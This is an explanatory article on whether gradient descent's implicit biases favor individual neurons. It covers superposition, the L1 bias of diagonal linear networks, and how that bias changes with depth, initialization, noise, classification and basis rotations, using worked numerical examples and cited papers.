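# Sparsity biases tied to a coordinate basis, and whether training favors individual neurons

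## Neurons, directions and what it means to favor a basis

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number inside a layer is the value of one neuron. Researchers have asked for decades whether a concept corresponds to a single neuron, so that one neuron responds to French text and another to cooking, or to a pattern across many neurons. The answer depends partly on training, because many settings of a network's weights fit the same data equally well and training ends at one of them. If it tends to end at settings that give each concept its own neuron, training favors the neuron basis.

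Early studies of image networks examined neurons one at a time. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this approach to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. They call this way of dividing a network naive, because single neurons in both artificial and biological networks seem to respond to several kinds of things. In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argued that neurons are workable units of analysis, though they granted that some have several meanings.

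If concepts sit on neurons, someone auditing a language model for hidden behavior can look directly at which neurons fire and what each one contributes. Otherwise, the auditor must first find where the concepts lie, usually by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to produce a dictionary of them, and must then trust the dictionary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the field as having begun with direct study and fallen back on dictionaries because networks looked like tangled knots. Working with neurons saves labor because they come with the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) notes that the usual tools for detecting and steering behavior, by contrast, need either a learned dictionary or labeled examples.

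### Two neurons, two features

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of all the neurons in a layer, for a given input to the network, form the layer's activation vector. If the layer has two neurons, this vector is a point in the plane, with the first neuron's output on the horizontal axis and the second neuron's on the vertical axis.

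A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and wrote with one in mind that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it also builds neurons into the idea of a feature. Their working picture of how networks store features is less contentious. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

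A two-neuron layer might represent the features "the text is French" and "the text is about cooking". If we ignore the nonlinear function, the two feature directions could equally well lie along the axes or at 45 degrees to them.

| Input | Features on the axes | Features at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| French, strength 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Cooking, strength 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| French 3, cooking 1 | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |

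Both layouts hold the same information. In the second, adding the two neurons' values and dividing by √2 gives the strength of French, and subtracting the first neuron's value from the second's and dividing by √2 gives the strength of cooking. The layouts differ by a rotation, which turns the whole plane without changing any length or angle.

A basis is a set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers. In the neuron basis, each axis is an individual neuron. Whether a vector looks sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, depends on the basis. NYU's *Lecture notes 1* (2016) give the example of a signal that has hardly any zeros when its values are listed point by point, but needs only a few nonzero coefficients when written as a sum of cosine waves.

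So far nothing makes the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input. If we multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate has changed. The nonlinear function breaks this symmetry. In the 45-degree layout, an input about cooking gives (−0.71, 0.71), which a ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). Decoding as before now gives French and cooking each at strength 0.5, although the input was only about cooking. If the features lay on the axes, the same input would be (0, 1), and the ReLU would leave it unchanged. Adding a constant large enough to keep both neurons positive would prevent the error, but then the ReLU would do nothing and the layer would be linear.

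A privileged basis is one that the architecture or the training procedure treats differently from its rotations. According to Elhage and colleagues, when a basis is privileged, there is a reason for features to line up with neurons and it makes sense to ask whether they do, but alignment is not guaranteed. They call a layer basis-aligned only if every feature direction has a single nonzero entry.

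### The diamond and the circle

Rotating a vector can change its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Rotation doesn't change its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, or ordinary length. The direction for French has L2 norm 1 in both layouts above, but its L1 norm is 1 on the axis and 1.41 at 45 degrees. A procedure that keeps L1 norms small can therefore favor the layout on the axis, while one that keeps L2 norms small has no preference between the two.

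A small fitting problem shows why minimizing the L1 norm tends to make some weights exactly zero. Suppose two weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, so the solutions form a line. A circle growing around the origin first touches this line at the solution with the smallest L2 norm, (0.4, 0.8), where both weights are nonzero. For the L1 norm, the growing shape is a diamond with its corners on the axes. It first touches the line at the corner (0, 1), where the first weight is exactly zero. A line parallel to one of the diamond's sides would touch along the whole side, but any other line first touches at a corner. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, used nearly the same picture to explain the lasso, a statistical method that caps the L1 norm of the coefficients to make some of them exactly zero. The circle has no corners and stays the same when the axes are rotated,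 whereas the diamond rotates with them.

The lasso explicitly penalizes the L1 norm. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency, without such a penalty, to reach one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the same equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, the error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 2)², and its gradient always points along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) can therefore move only along that line, and they reach a solution at (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest L2 norm of all the solutions even though the error includes no penalty on that norm. Gradient descent is also rotation-equivariant, meaning that if the problem and the starting point are rotated, the result rotates with them. A diagonal linear network, which builds each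 weight from products of parameters belonging to that coordinate alone, ends near (0, 1) instead if its parameters start out small enough.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the paper's own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

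Whether a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things depends partly on how the observer interprets it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John".

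The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

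The drawback is interference between features. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbors. This does little harm if features rarely occur together, and adding a suitable negative constant before a ReLU can remove the small false readings.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because five features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only two. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. In the layer with features at 45 degrees, the second neuron is polysemantic because it rises for both French and cooking. That layer has only two features in two dimensions, though, so a single rotation puts each feature on its own axis. No rotation can do that for the pentagon. In Elhage and colleagues' algebraic version of this test, the feature directions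 are the columns of a matrix W, and there is superposition when WᵀW is not invertible. For the two directions at 45 degrees, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is invertible. For the pentagon, it is a five-by-five matrix of rank two, which has no inverse.

Rotated features can arise because they suit the computation. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network with four ReLU neurons that learns to multiply two independent numbers, x and y. Since xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], a natural solution has some neurons respond to x + y and others to x − y, and the network approximates the squares from those. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron responds to both. The post considers the objection that x + y and x − y are the real features. It does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a full-sized model, and it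 grants that superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see. Cammarata goes further and disputes that superposition explains even the famous early examples from image models.

### Four meanings of "training favors neurons"

The phrase can run together at least four claims:

- The network uses few neurons, and the rest of the layer contributes nothing on any input.
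- Each neuron reads few inputs, because most of its incoming weights are zero.
- Few neurons are active on any one input, though different inputs may activate different ones.
- Each feature sits on one neuron.

The question here is whether features align with the neuron basis, and only the claim that each feature sits on one neuron addresses it. The other claims are about kinds of sparsity, and none of them implies alignment. For example, a layer of a thousand neurons could have 998 dead neurons and represent the features for French and cooking along directions at 45 degrees to the axes of the remaining two. In the multiplication network, each neuron receives only two inputs but still mixes them.

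A layer's activity can be sparse without its features aligning with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain the result with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The argument depends on cross-entropy, the loss function that language models use, and Bricken and colleagues note that under squared error the polysemantic neuron's advantage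 can vanish or reverse.

Some of the 2026 evidence about neurons concerns their activity rather than their alignment with concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, but accept that concepts need not align with single neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to prevent their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Neither trend shows what any of those neurons responds to.

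Alignment does not imply sparsity either. A neuron that tracked only sentence length would align exactly with a feature but be active on every input.

### Three places where coordinates occur

The answer also depends on which coordinates are meant. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every block of the network reads from and adds to. Some of these blocks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which expand the vector into a wider hidden layer, apply a nonlinear function there, and project the result back down. The units of that wider layer are the transformer's neurons. Shone and Dunlap describe each neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream.

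MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Elhage and colleagues class the residual stream with word embeddings, which have no privileged basis. One can rotate the stream, undo the rotation wherever a block reads from it, and rotate each block's output to match, without changing what the model computes. The architecture therefore gives features no reason to align with the stream's individual coordinates, called channels. A training procedure that handles each parameter separately might still favor the channels.

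For network inputs, people fix the axes before training begins, when they decide that one column of a table will hold blood pressure and the next one age. Training cannot change what an input axis represents, only how many of the inputs the model uses. The bias of diagonal linear networks toward few nonzero weights is therefore a bias toward using few inputs. Extending that result to hidden neurons requires a further argument, because training also determines what each axis in a hidden layer represents.

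## How products of parameters create an L1 bias

A diagonal linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can represent exactly the functions that ordinary linear regression can. It differs only in how it stores the weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyzed a version in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* in which the weight on input i is

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

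and training adjusts uᵢ and vᵢ. Drawn as a network, each input feeds two hidden units of its own, one with a positive and one with a negative effect on the output. The squares arise because each unit has the same incoming and outgoing weight. Subtracting vᵢ² allows negative weights. It also lets training begin at βᵢ = 0 without setting uᵢ and vᵢ to zero, where the gradient vanishes and neither would ever move. All the parameters start at the same positive number, α.

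When α is large, training reaches a solution close to the one with the smallest L2 norm, which Woodworth and colleagues call the kernel regime. When α is small, the solution is instead close to the one with the smallest L1 norm, which they call the rich regime.

### From the gradient to a hyperbolic sine

Suppose the training data require Xβ = y, where each row of X is one example, and there are more weights than examples, so that many solutions exist. Training reduces the squared error L, the sum of the squared entries of Xβ − y, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let gᵢ be the slope of L with respect to βᵢ. Changing uᵢ changes βᵢ at the rate 2uᵢ, and changing vᵢ changes it at the rate −2vᵢ, so the chain rule gives

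duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ.

Each parameter therefore changes in proportion to its own size, whereas in ordinary regression βᵢ would change at the rate −gᵢ regardless of its size.

Let Gᵢ be the total of gᵢ accumulated over training. The solutions are uᵢ = α exp(−2Gᵢ) and vᵢ = α exp(2Gᵢ), and the product uᵢvᵢ stays at α² throughout. Squaring and subtracting gives

βᵢ = α²[exp(−4Gᵢ) − exp(4Gᵢ)] = 2α² sinh(−4Gᵢ).

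The hyperbolic sine, sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, is nearly equal to x when x is small and grows exponentially when x is large.

The data restrict the values that the Gᵢ can take together. The vector of slopes is g = 2Xᵀ(Xβ − y), which is always a combination of the rows of X, so its accumulated total is too. At the end of training there is therefore some vector ν, with one entry per example, for which

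βᵢ = 2α² sinh((Xᵀν)ᵢ).

Ordinary regression started from zero satisfies the same condition without the sinh, βᵢ = (Xᵀν)ᵢ, so it reaches the solution with the smallest L2 norm. The sinh acts on each coordinate separately, so the same problem written in a rotated basis would generally lead to a different solution.

### The function that training minimizes

Woodworth and colleagues then looked for a penalty p(β₁) + p(β₂) + … whose minimum, among the solutions of Xβ = y, has exactly this form. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the minimum of such a penalty satisfies p′(βᵢ) = (Xᵀν)ᵢ for some ν. Inverting the sinh in the formula above gives arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = (Xᵀν)ᵢ. The two conditions match if p′(β) = arcsinh(β/2α²), and integrating from zero gives

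p(β) = α² q(β/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The second derivative of q, 1/√(4 + z²), is always positive, so the penalty has only one minimum on the set of solutions. If gradient flow reaches zero error, it ends at that minimum. This penalty is the network's implicit bias, and it follows from the squares and the starting point. Woodworth and colleagues assumed that the error reaches zero, but *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) cites a later proof that it does whenever a solution exists.

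For small z, q(z) is about z²/4. When α is large, every βᵢ/α² is small and the penalty is close to the sum of βᵢ²/4α², which is smallest when the L2 norm is smallest. For large z, q(z) is about |z|(ln|z| − 1), so when α is small each nonzero weight contributes about

|βᵢ| [ln(1/α²) + ln|βᵢ| − 1].

As α shrinks, ln(1/α²) grows without limit while the other terms in the brackets stay fixed, so the penalty increasingly resembles the L1 norm multiplied by ln(1/α²).

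The slope p′ shows why this favors zeros. An L2 penalty, β², has a slope proportional to β, so spreading a total over many small weights keeps the penalty low. When α is small, p′ = arcsinh(β/2α²) rises steeply near zero and then almost levels off. The first small increase in a weight then adds nearly as much penalty per unit as later ones, so spreading the total reduces the penalty only slightly.

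### One equation, worked through

The earlier equation, now written β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, has the L2 solution (0.4, 0.8) and the L1 solution (0, 1). The matrix X has the single row (1, 2), so ν is a single number, s, and the formula becomes β₁ = 2α² sinh(s) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(2s). Substituting these into the equation gives

sinh(s) + 2 sinh(2s) = 1/α².

At α = 1, s is about 0.196 and training ends at (0.39, 0.80), close to the L2 solution. At α = 0.01, s is about 4.60 and training ends at (0.010, 0.995), close to the L1 solution. The first weight stays above zero for every positive α.

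The start of training explains these numbers. While both weights are near zero, the slopes are g₁ = −4 and g₂ = −8, so u₁ grows as α·exp(8t) and u₂ as α·exp(16t). To bring β₂ to about 1, u₂ must grow by a factor of 1/α. In the same time, u₁ grows only by the square root of that factor, reaching √α and bringing β₁ to about α. By then the error has nearly vanished and growth stops. Because doubling the slope squares the growth factor, a smaller α requires more growth and leaves a larger ratio between the two weights. When α = 1, the parameters need to change so little that the exponential has almost no effect.

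### How small the starting value must be

In this example, α = 0.01 is small enough to give a result close to the L1 solution. Other equations, such as β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 1.1, need a far smaller α. The L1 solution of this equation is also (0, 1), but the second input is only slightly more useful than the first.

| Starting value α | β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 | β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | (0.50, 0.55) |
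| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | (0.42, 0.62) |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | (0.32, 0.71) |
| 0.001 | (0.001, 1.000) | (0.23, 0.79) |
| Smallest L1 norm | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

To bring β₁ down to 0.01 in the second equation, α must be about 10⁻¹¹. If both inputs are equally useful, as in β₁ + β₂ = 1, no starting value gives a sparse result, because the two weights grow identically and end at (0.5, 0.5). All nonnegative solutions minimize the L1 norm here, and the remaining term |βᵢ| ln|βᵢ| favors the most even one.

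Woodworth and colleagues proved that training comes within a fraction ε of the smallest L1 norm whenever α is below a bound that shrinks like exp(−d/ε), where d is the number of weights and the smallest L1 norm is 1. This bound can be far smaller than necessary. For β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 and ε = 0.01, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, but an α of 0.02 is enough. They also proved that, with a thousand weights, the penalty can be proportional to the L1 norm to within 10 percent for all vectors only if α is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

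Matt and Stöger found the exact rate for a given problem, provided that it has a unique L1 solution. The distance between the trained solution and the L1 solution shrinks like α to the power 2(1 − ϱ), where ϱ is a number between 0 and 1. To find ϱ, consider changes to the weights that leave the fit intact. Such a change can add to weights that are zero in the L1 solution while reducing the others, and ϱ is the largest reduction available per unit added. In β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, raising β₁ by 1 lowers β₂ by ½, so ϱ = ½ and the distance shrinks in proportion to α. In β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 1.1, ϱ is about 0.91 and the exponent is only 0.18. (Matt and Stöger write the rate as α^(1−ϱ), because their α is the starting value of u² rather than of u.)

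Noise in the data pushes ϱ toward 1. Matt and Stöger simulated 60 random measurements of a vector with 300 entries, five of them nonzero. As α shrank, the distance to the L1 solution fell quickly without noise but much more slowly with it. An exact fit to noisy data needs many more nonzero weights, so there are more ways to trade one weight for another with little increase in the L1 norm.

Small starting values are useful when the true weights are sparse. Woodworth and colleagues note that if only r of the d true weights are nonzero, the L1 solution needs on the order of r·log d examples to predict well, whereas the L2 solution needs on the order of d. But a smaller α also means that training takes longer to move away from the point where all parameters are zero. This is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the error is not at a minimum.

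### Coordinates switch on one at a time

A weight stays negligible until its parameter has grown by a factor of roughly 1/α, which takes time proportional to ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate. If α is tiny, even modest differences in growth rate make different weights become noticeable at widely separated times. Once a weight is noticeable, the time needed to adjust it does not depend on α. The training error therefore stays level for long periods, with sudden drops between them.

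Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out the whole path the weights take in the limit of vanishing α. With time measured in units of ln(1/α), the weights rest at one point, jump to another, and so on until they reach the L1 solution. At each resting point, the nonzero weights fit the data as well as they can while the others stay at zero. These points are saddles of the training error because making another weight nonzero would reduce it.

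A running total determines when each weight becomes nonzero. For each coordinate, Pesme and Flammarion add up the negative of the slope over time and scale the total so that reaching 1 or −1 corresponds to growth by the required factor. The weight is zero while the total is strictly between −1 and 1, and it can be positive only when the total is at 1 and negative only when the total is at −1.

Weights can also switch off again. In one of their examples, the data have the unique solution (−0.2, 2), and the path runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first weight switches on with the wrong sign because its input is correlated with the second input, whose weight is still zero. Once the second weight switches on, the first returns to zero. The first weight can become negative only after its running total has moved from 1 to −1.

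The path is simpler when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true weights are few and clearly different in size. Pesme and Flammarion showed that the weights then switch on from largest to smallest and none switches off. Each weight appears at a time of roughly ln(1/α) divided by its size. The procedure for computing the path resembles one that statisticians use to follow the lasso solution as its penalty weakens, although the lasso solution changes continuously instead of jumping.

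*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this account to products of three or more parameters and to a wider class of two-layer diagonal networks. In the limit of infinitesimal initialization, these networks minimize a modified L1 norm, which multiplies each |βᵢ| by a constant that can depend on the coordinate and the sign of βᵢ. The constant measures how long the weight takes to grow from its starting point under a fixed slope. In the wider two-layer class, it depends on how sharply the weight, as a function of its parameters, curves at zero.

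With three or more factors, the constants depend on the relative sizes of the starting values, even when all of them shrink toward zero together. This can change which weights end up nonzero. For example, if the constant for β₂ is more than twice the constant for β₁, the modified norm on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 is smallest at (2, 0), which is as sparse as (0, 1) but uses the other input. For the squared parameters of Woodworth and colleagues, fixed ratios between the starting values make no difference in the limit, because doubling a starting value subtracts only ln 2 from a growth time of about ln(1/α). With three factors, doubling a starting value halves the growth time.

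### Depth

A diagonal network of depth D has weights βᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ. Woodworth and colleagues showed that when all parameters start at the same value α, gradient flow approaches the ordinary L1 solution as α goes to zero, at every depth from two upward. This surprised them because an explicit penalty on the squared parameters amounts to penalizing the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/D), which is the L1 norm at depth two but favors sparsity more strongly at greater depths. The bias of gradient flow is therefore not just a preference for small parameters.

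With greater depth, training reaches the L1 solution from larger starting values. The slope of |β| is 1 for every positive β. At depth two, the slope of the penalty is about ln(|β|/α²), which keeps rising as β grows, so the penalty per unit is still higher for large weights than for small ones. At depth three and above, the slope levels off at a fixed value, which makes the penalty more like the L1 norm.

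The effect is large in the harder of the two equations, β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 1.1. If each power starts at 10⁻⁴, which at depth two means α = 0.01, β₁ ends at 0.32 at depth two and at about 0.04 at depth three. Matt and Stöger proved that from depth three on, the distance to the L1 solution shrinks in proportion to the starting value of uᴰ, whatever the value of ϱ. In a simulation with slightly noisy data, their deeper networks started from values they considered practical and estimated the true weights about as well as exact L1 minimization. The depth-two network did not reach this accuracy even when u² started at 10⁻⁷.

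But deeper networks learn more slowly at first. In a network of depth D, each parameter grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power D − 1, so small parameters grow very slowly. The time before the first weight appears is proportional to 1/α at depth three and to ln(1/α) at depth two.

### Balance between layers, and width

Squaring a parameter forces the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden unit to be equal. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) let them differ, so each βᵢ is a difference of two products, ab − a′b′, with the factors of each product in different layers. Both products start with the same factors. The solution then follows the earlier formula, with 2α² replaced by the initial value of a² + b².

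Two networks can therefore start with equally small products and end with different biases. If a and b both start at 0.01, the product is 10⁻⁴ and training on the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 leads to (0.010, 0.995), as before. If a starts at 1 and b at 0.0001, the product is the same, but a² + b² is about 1 and training ends near (0.38, 0.81). In this unbalanced network, b changes most early in training while a stays near 1, so the weight changes almost as it would in ordinary regression, without the compounding. Azulay and colleagues conclude that balanced layers help training reach the rich regime, though they also prove that fully connected linear networks with tiny starting values tend toward the smallest L2 norm.

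Width can have a similar effect. Woodworth and colleagues gave each input k parallel products with random starting values. The products partly cancel, so the starting weight can be close to zero while the sum of the squared parameters is large. They found that the bias depends on the typical size of the starting weight multiplied by √k, so a very wide network can favor small L2 norms even when its initial output is nearly zero.

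Practical networks may start near the boundary between the two regimes. When Woodworth and colleagues multiplied the standard starting weights of several nonlinear networks by a factor α, they found that α = 1 lay just outside the kernel regime. They based this on test error and how much the networks' gradients changed during training, neither of which measures sparsity.

### Noise and step size

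Real training takes finite steps and usually estimates each gradient from a few randomly chosen examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Both departures from gradient flow can reduce the effective value of α. Under gradient flow, uᵢvᵢ stays at α². A finite step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − x and vᵢ by 1 + x, where x is proportional to the step size and the slope, so it multiplies their product by 1 − x². Random errors in the slope have the same effect even if they average to zero. For example, if one step multiplies uᵢ by 1.1 and vᵢ by 0.9, and the next does the reverse, both parameters end at 99 percent of their original values.

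Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, made this precise with a continuous model of stochastic gradient descent. For sufficiently small step sizes, they proved that with high probability the noisy process ends at the minimum of the same penalty, with α replaced for each coordinate by

α·exp(−2γhᵢS).

In this formula, γ is the step size, hᵢ is the average square of input i, and S is the training loss summed over the run. A run whose loss falls slowly therefore has a smaller effective α and a stronger bias toward sparsity. They also trained on 40 examples with 100 inputs each, only five of which mattered. For the starting values they tried, stochastic gradient descent predicted new data better than ordinary gradient descent.

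Their theorem covers small steps. Even and colleagues (2023) studied large steps in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*. Matt and Stöger summarize the result by saying that combining large steps with stochastic gradients also reduces the effective starting value. They attribute the same effect to adding random noise to the training labels and to weight normalization, which trains the length and direction of a weight vector separately.

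### Classification

So far the network has had to match numerical targets exactly. In classification it only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, and the usual losses never reach zero. The exponential loss, for example, keeps falling as the weights of a correct classifier grow, so training keeps increasing them without limit, and only their direction converges.

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) showed in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that the bias in classification depends on both α and how long training continues. The penalty derived above depends on βᵢ/α². In regression, the data fix the size of the weights, so this ratio becomes large only if α is small. In classification, the weights grow roughly in proportion to ln(1/ε), where ε is the current training loss, so training longer has much the same effect as starting from smaller values.

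For large α and depth two, they proved that the quantity

μ = α²/ln(1/ε)

has the role that α² has in regression. The proof requires that the examples closest to the boundary remain the same late in training. While μ is large, the classifier is close to the one with the smallest L2 norm among those that keep every example at least a fixed distance inside its correct side. As μ approaches zero, the classifier approaches the corresponding L1 solution.

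Reaching that limit can require extremely low losses. For a dataset of three examples with α = 100, Moroshko and colleagues calculated that training must reduce the loss to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ to move noticeably away from the L2 solution. Getting close to the L1 solution would require a loss with about four million zeros after the decimal point. Even with α = 1, getting close requires a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

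Greater depth reduces the accuracy required, just as it reduces the need for small starting values in regression. It can also change which solution training eventually approaches. The theory suggests that training forever at a depth D of three or more leads to solutions that at least locally minimize the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/D), which may differ from the L1 solution. In some simulations at depth three, the classifier first moved toward the L1 solution and then away from it.

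At ordinary settings, the bias lies between these limits. With α = 1 and a training loss of 10⁻¹⁰, μ is about 0.04, which corresponds to a starting value of about 0.2 in the regression problem.

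## What becomes of the bias when the basis changes

A diagonal linear network multiplies parameters separately for each input. Placing a fixed rotation in front of the network changes what those products represent. With two inputs and a turn of 45 degrees, the network stores

ρ₁ = (β₁ + β₂)/√2 and ρ₂ = (β₂ − β₁)/√2

as differences of squares, instead of β₁ and β₂. It can still represent every pair of weights, and the data stay the same. In the new coordinates, the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 becomes 3ρ₁ + ρ₂ = 2√2. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is ρ₁ = 2√2/3, or about 0.94, and ρ₂ = 0. In the original coordinates this is β = (2/3, 2/3), so the solution is sparse in the turned axes and dense in the original ones.

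For any starting value α, the sinh formula now gives the trained weights as ρ₁ = 2α² sinh(3s) and ρ₂ = 2α² sinh(s), where the equation determines s. All results below are values of (β₁, β₂).

| Starting value α | Products along the original axes | Products along the turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | (0.41, 0.80) |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | (0.63, 0.69) |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | (0.665, 0.668) |
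| Smallest L1 norm in those axes | (0, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) |

At α = 1, both networks end near (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest L2 norm. That point is the same whichever axes we use. As α shrinks, the two networks' solutions move apart.

With a single training example, a tiny α puts all the weight on the axis closest in direction to that example. For the example (1, 2), the closest original axis is the vertical one, 27 degrees away, and the closest turned axis is the diagonal, 18 degrees away. If we turned the axes by 63.4 degrees, one of them would lie along (1, 2), and the L1 solution would be (0.4, 0.8), the same as the L2 solution.

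### Where the parameters multiply

Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this result. In the two-layer case, their theorem covers any network whose output has the form

a₁b₁(Sx)₁ + a₂b₂(Sx)₂ + …

Here x is the input, S is a fixed matrix, and a and b are rotated copies of the first and second layers' parameters. The products ρⱼ = aⱼbⱼ are the network's weights on the transformed input Sx. For regression, Yun and colleagues start the last layer at zero and the others at matching values with no zero entries in the rotated coordinates. Gradient flow then minimizes a function that approaches the L1 norm of ρ as the starting values shrink and a weighted L2 norm as they grow. With three or more layers, unequal starting values also make the L1 norm a weighted one, as in diagonal networks.

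The bias depends on which combinations of parameters multiply each other, and on which combination of inputs each product multiplies. The coordinates in which a computer stores the parameters don't affect it. Gradient descent is rotation-equivariant, so training the stored parameters has the same effect as training their rotated copies a and b.

The matrix S does not have to be a rotation. If it triples the first input and leaves the second alone, then ρ₁ = β₁/3 and the L1 norm of ρ is |β₁|/3 + |β₂|. This weighting, like unequal starting values in deeper diagonal networks, can move the solution from (0, 1) to (2, 0), so changing the units of one input can change which input the solution uses. Yun and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a solution that is sparse after some transformation can build that transformation into the network as S.

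### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks have such a transformation built in, although nobody puts it there explicitly. A convolutional layer slides one short list of weights, the filter, along the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Take a layer with two inputs and a filter (w₁, w₂) that wraps around at the end. Its outputs are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and w₁x₂ + w₂x₁. If a final layer combines them with weights a₁ and a₂, the whole network is linear, with

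β₁ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ and β₂ = a₁w₂ + a₂w₁.

Adding and subtracting these gives

β₁ + β₂ = (a₁ + a₂)(w₁ + w₂) and β₁ − β₂ = (a₁ − a₂)(w₁ − w₂).

The parameters therefore multiply along the sum and difference of the two weights, which are the axes turned by 45 degrees. The regression theorem applies if a₁ and a₂ start at zero and the filter starts at tiny values with w₁ ≠ ±w₂. Training on the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 then approaches (2/3, 2/3).

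The sum and the difference are the Fourier components of a two-point signal. The Fourier transform rewrites a longer signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues showed in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) that a linear convolutional network whose filters are as wide as the input is a diagonal network in the Fourier basis, meaning that each Fourier coefficient of β is the product of the layers' corresponding coefficients.

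The results are for classification on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. In a two-layer network, the direction of β converges to the L1 solution for classification, with the norm taken over the Fourier coefficients. With L layers, it converges to a stationary point of the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes, each raised to the power 2/L. The proofs assume that the loss goes to zero and that the parameters and gradients converge in direction.

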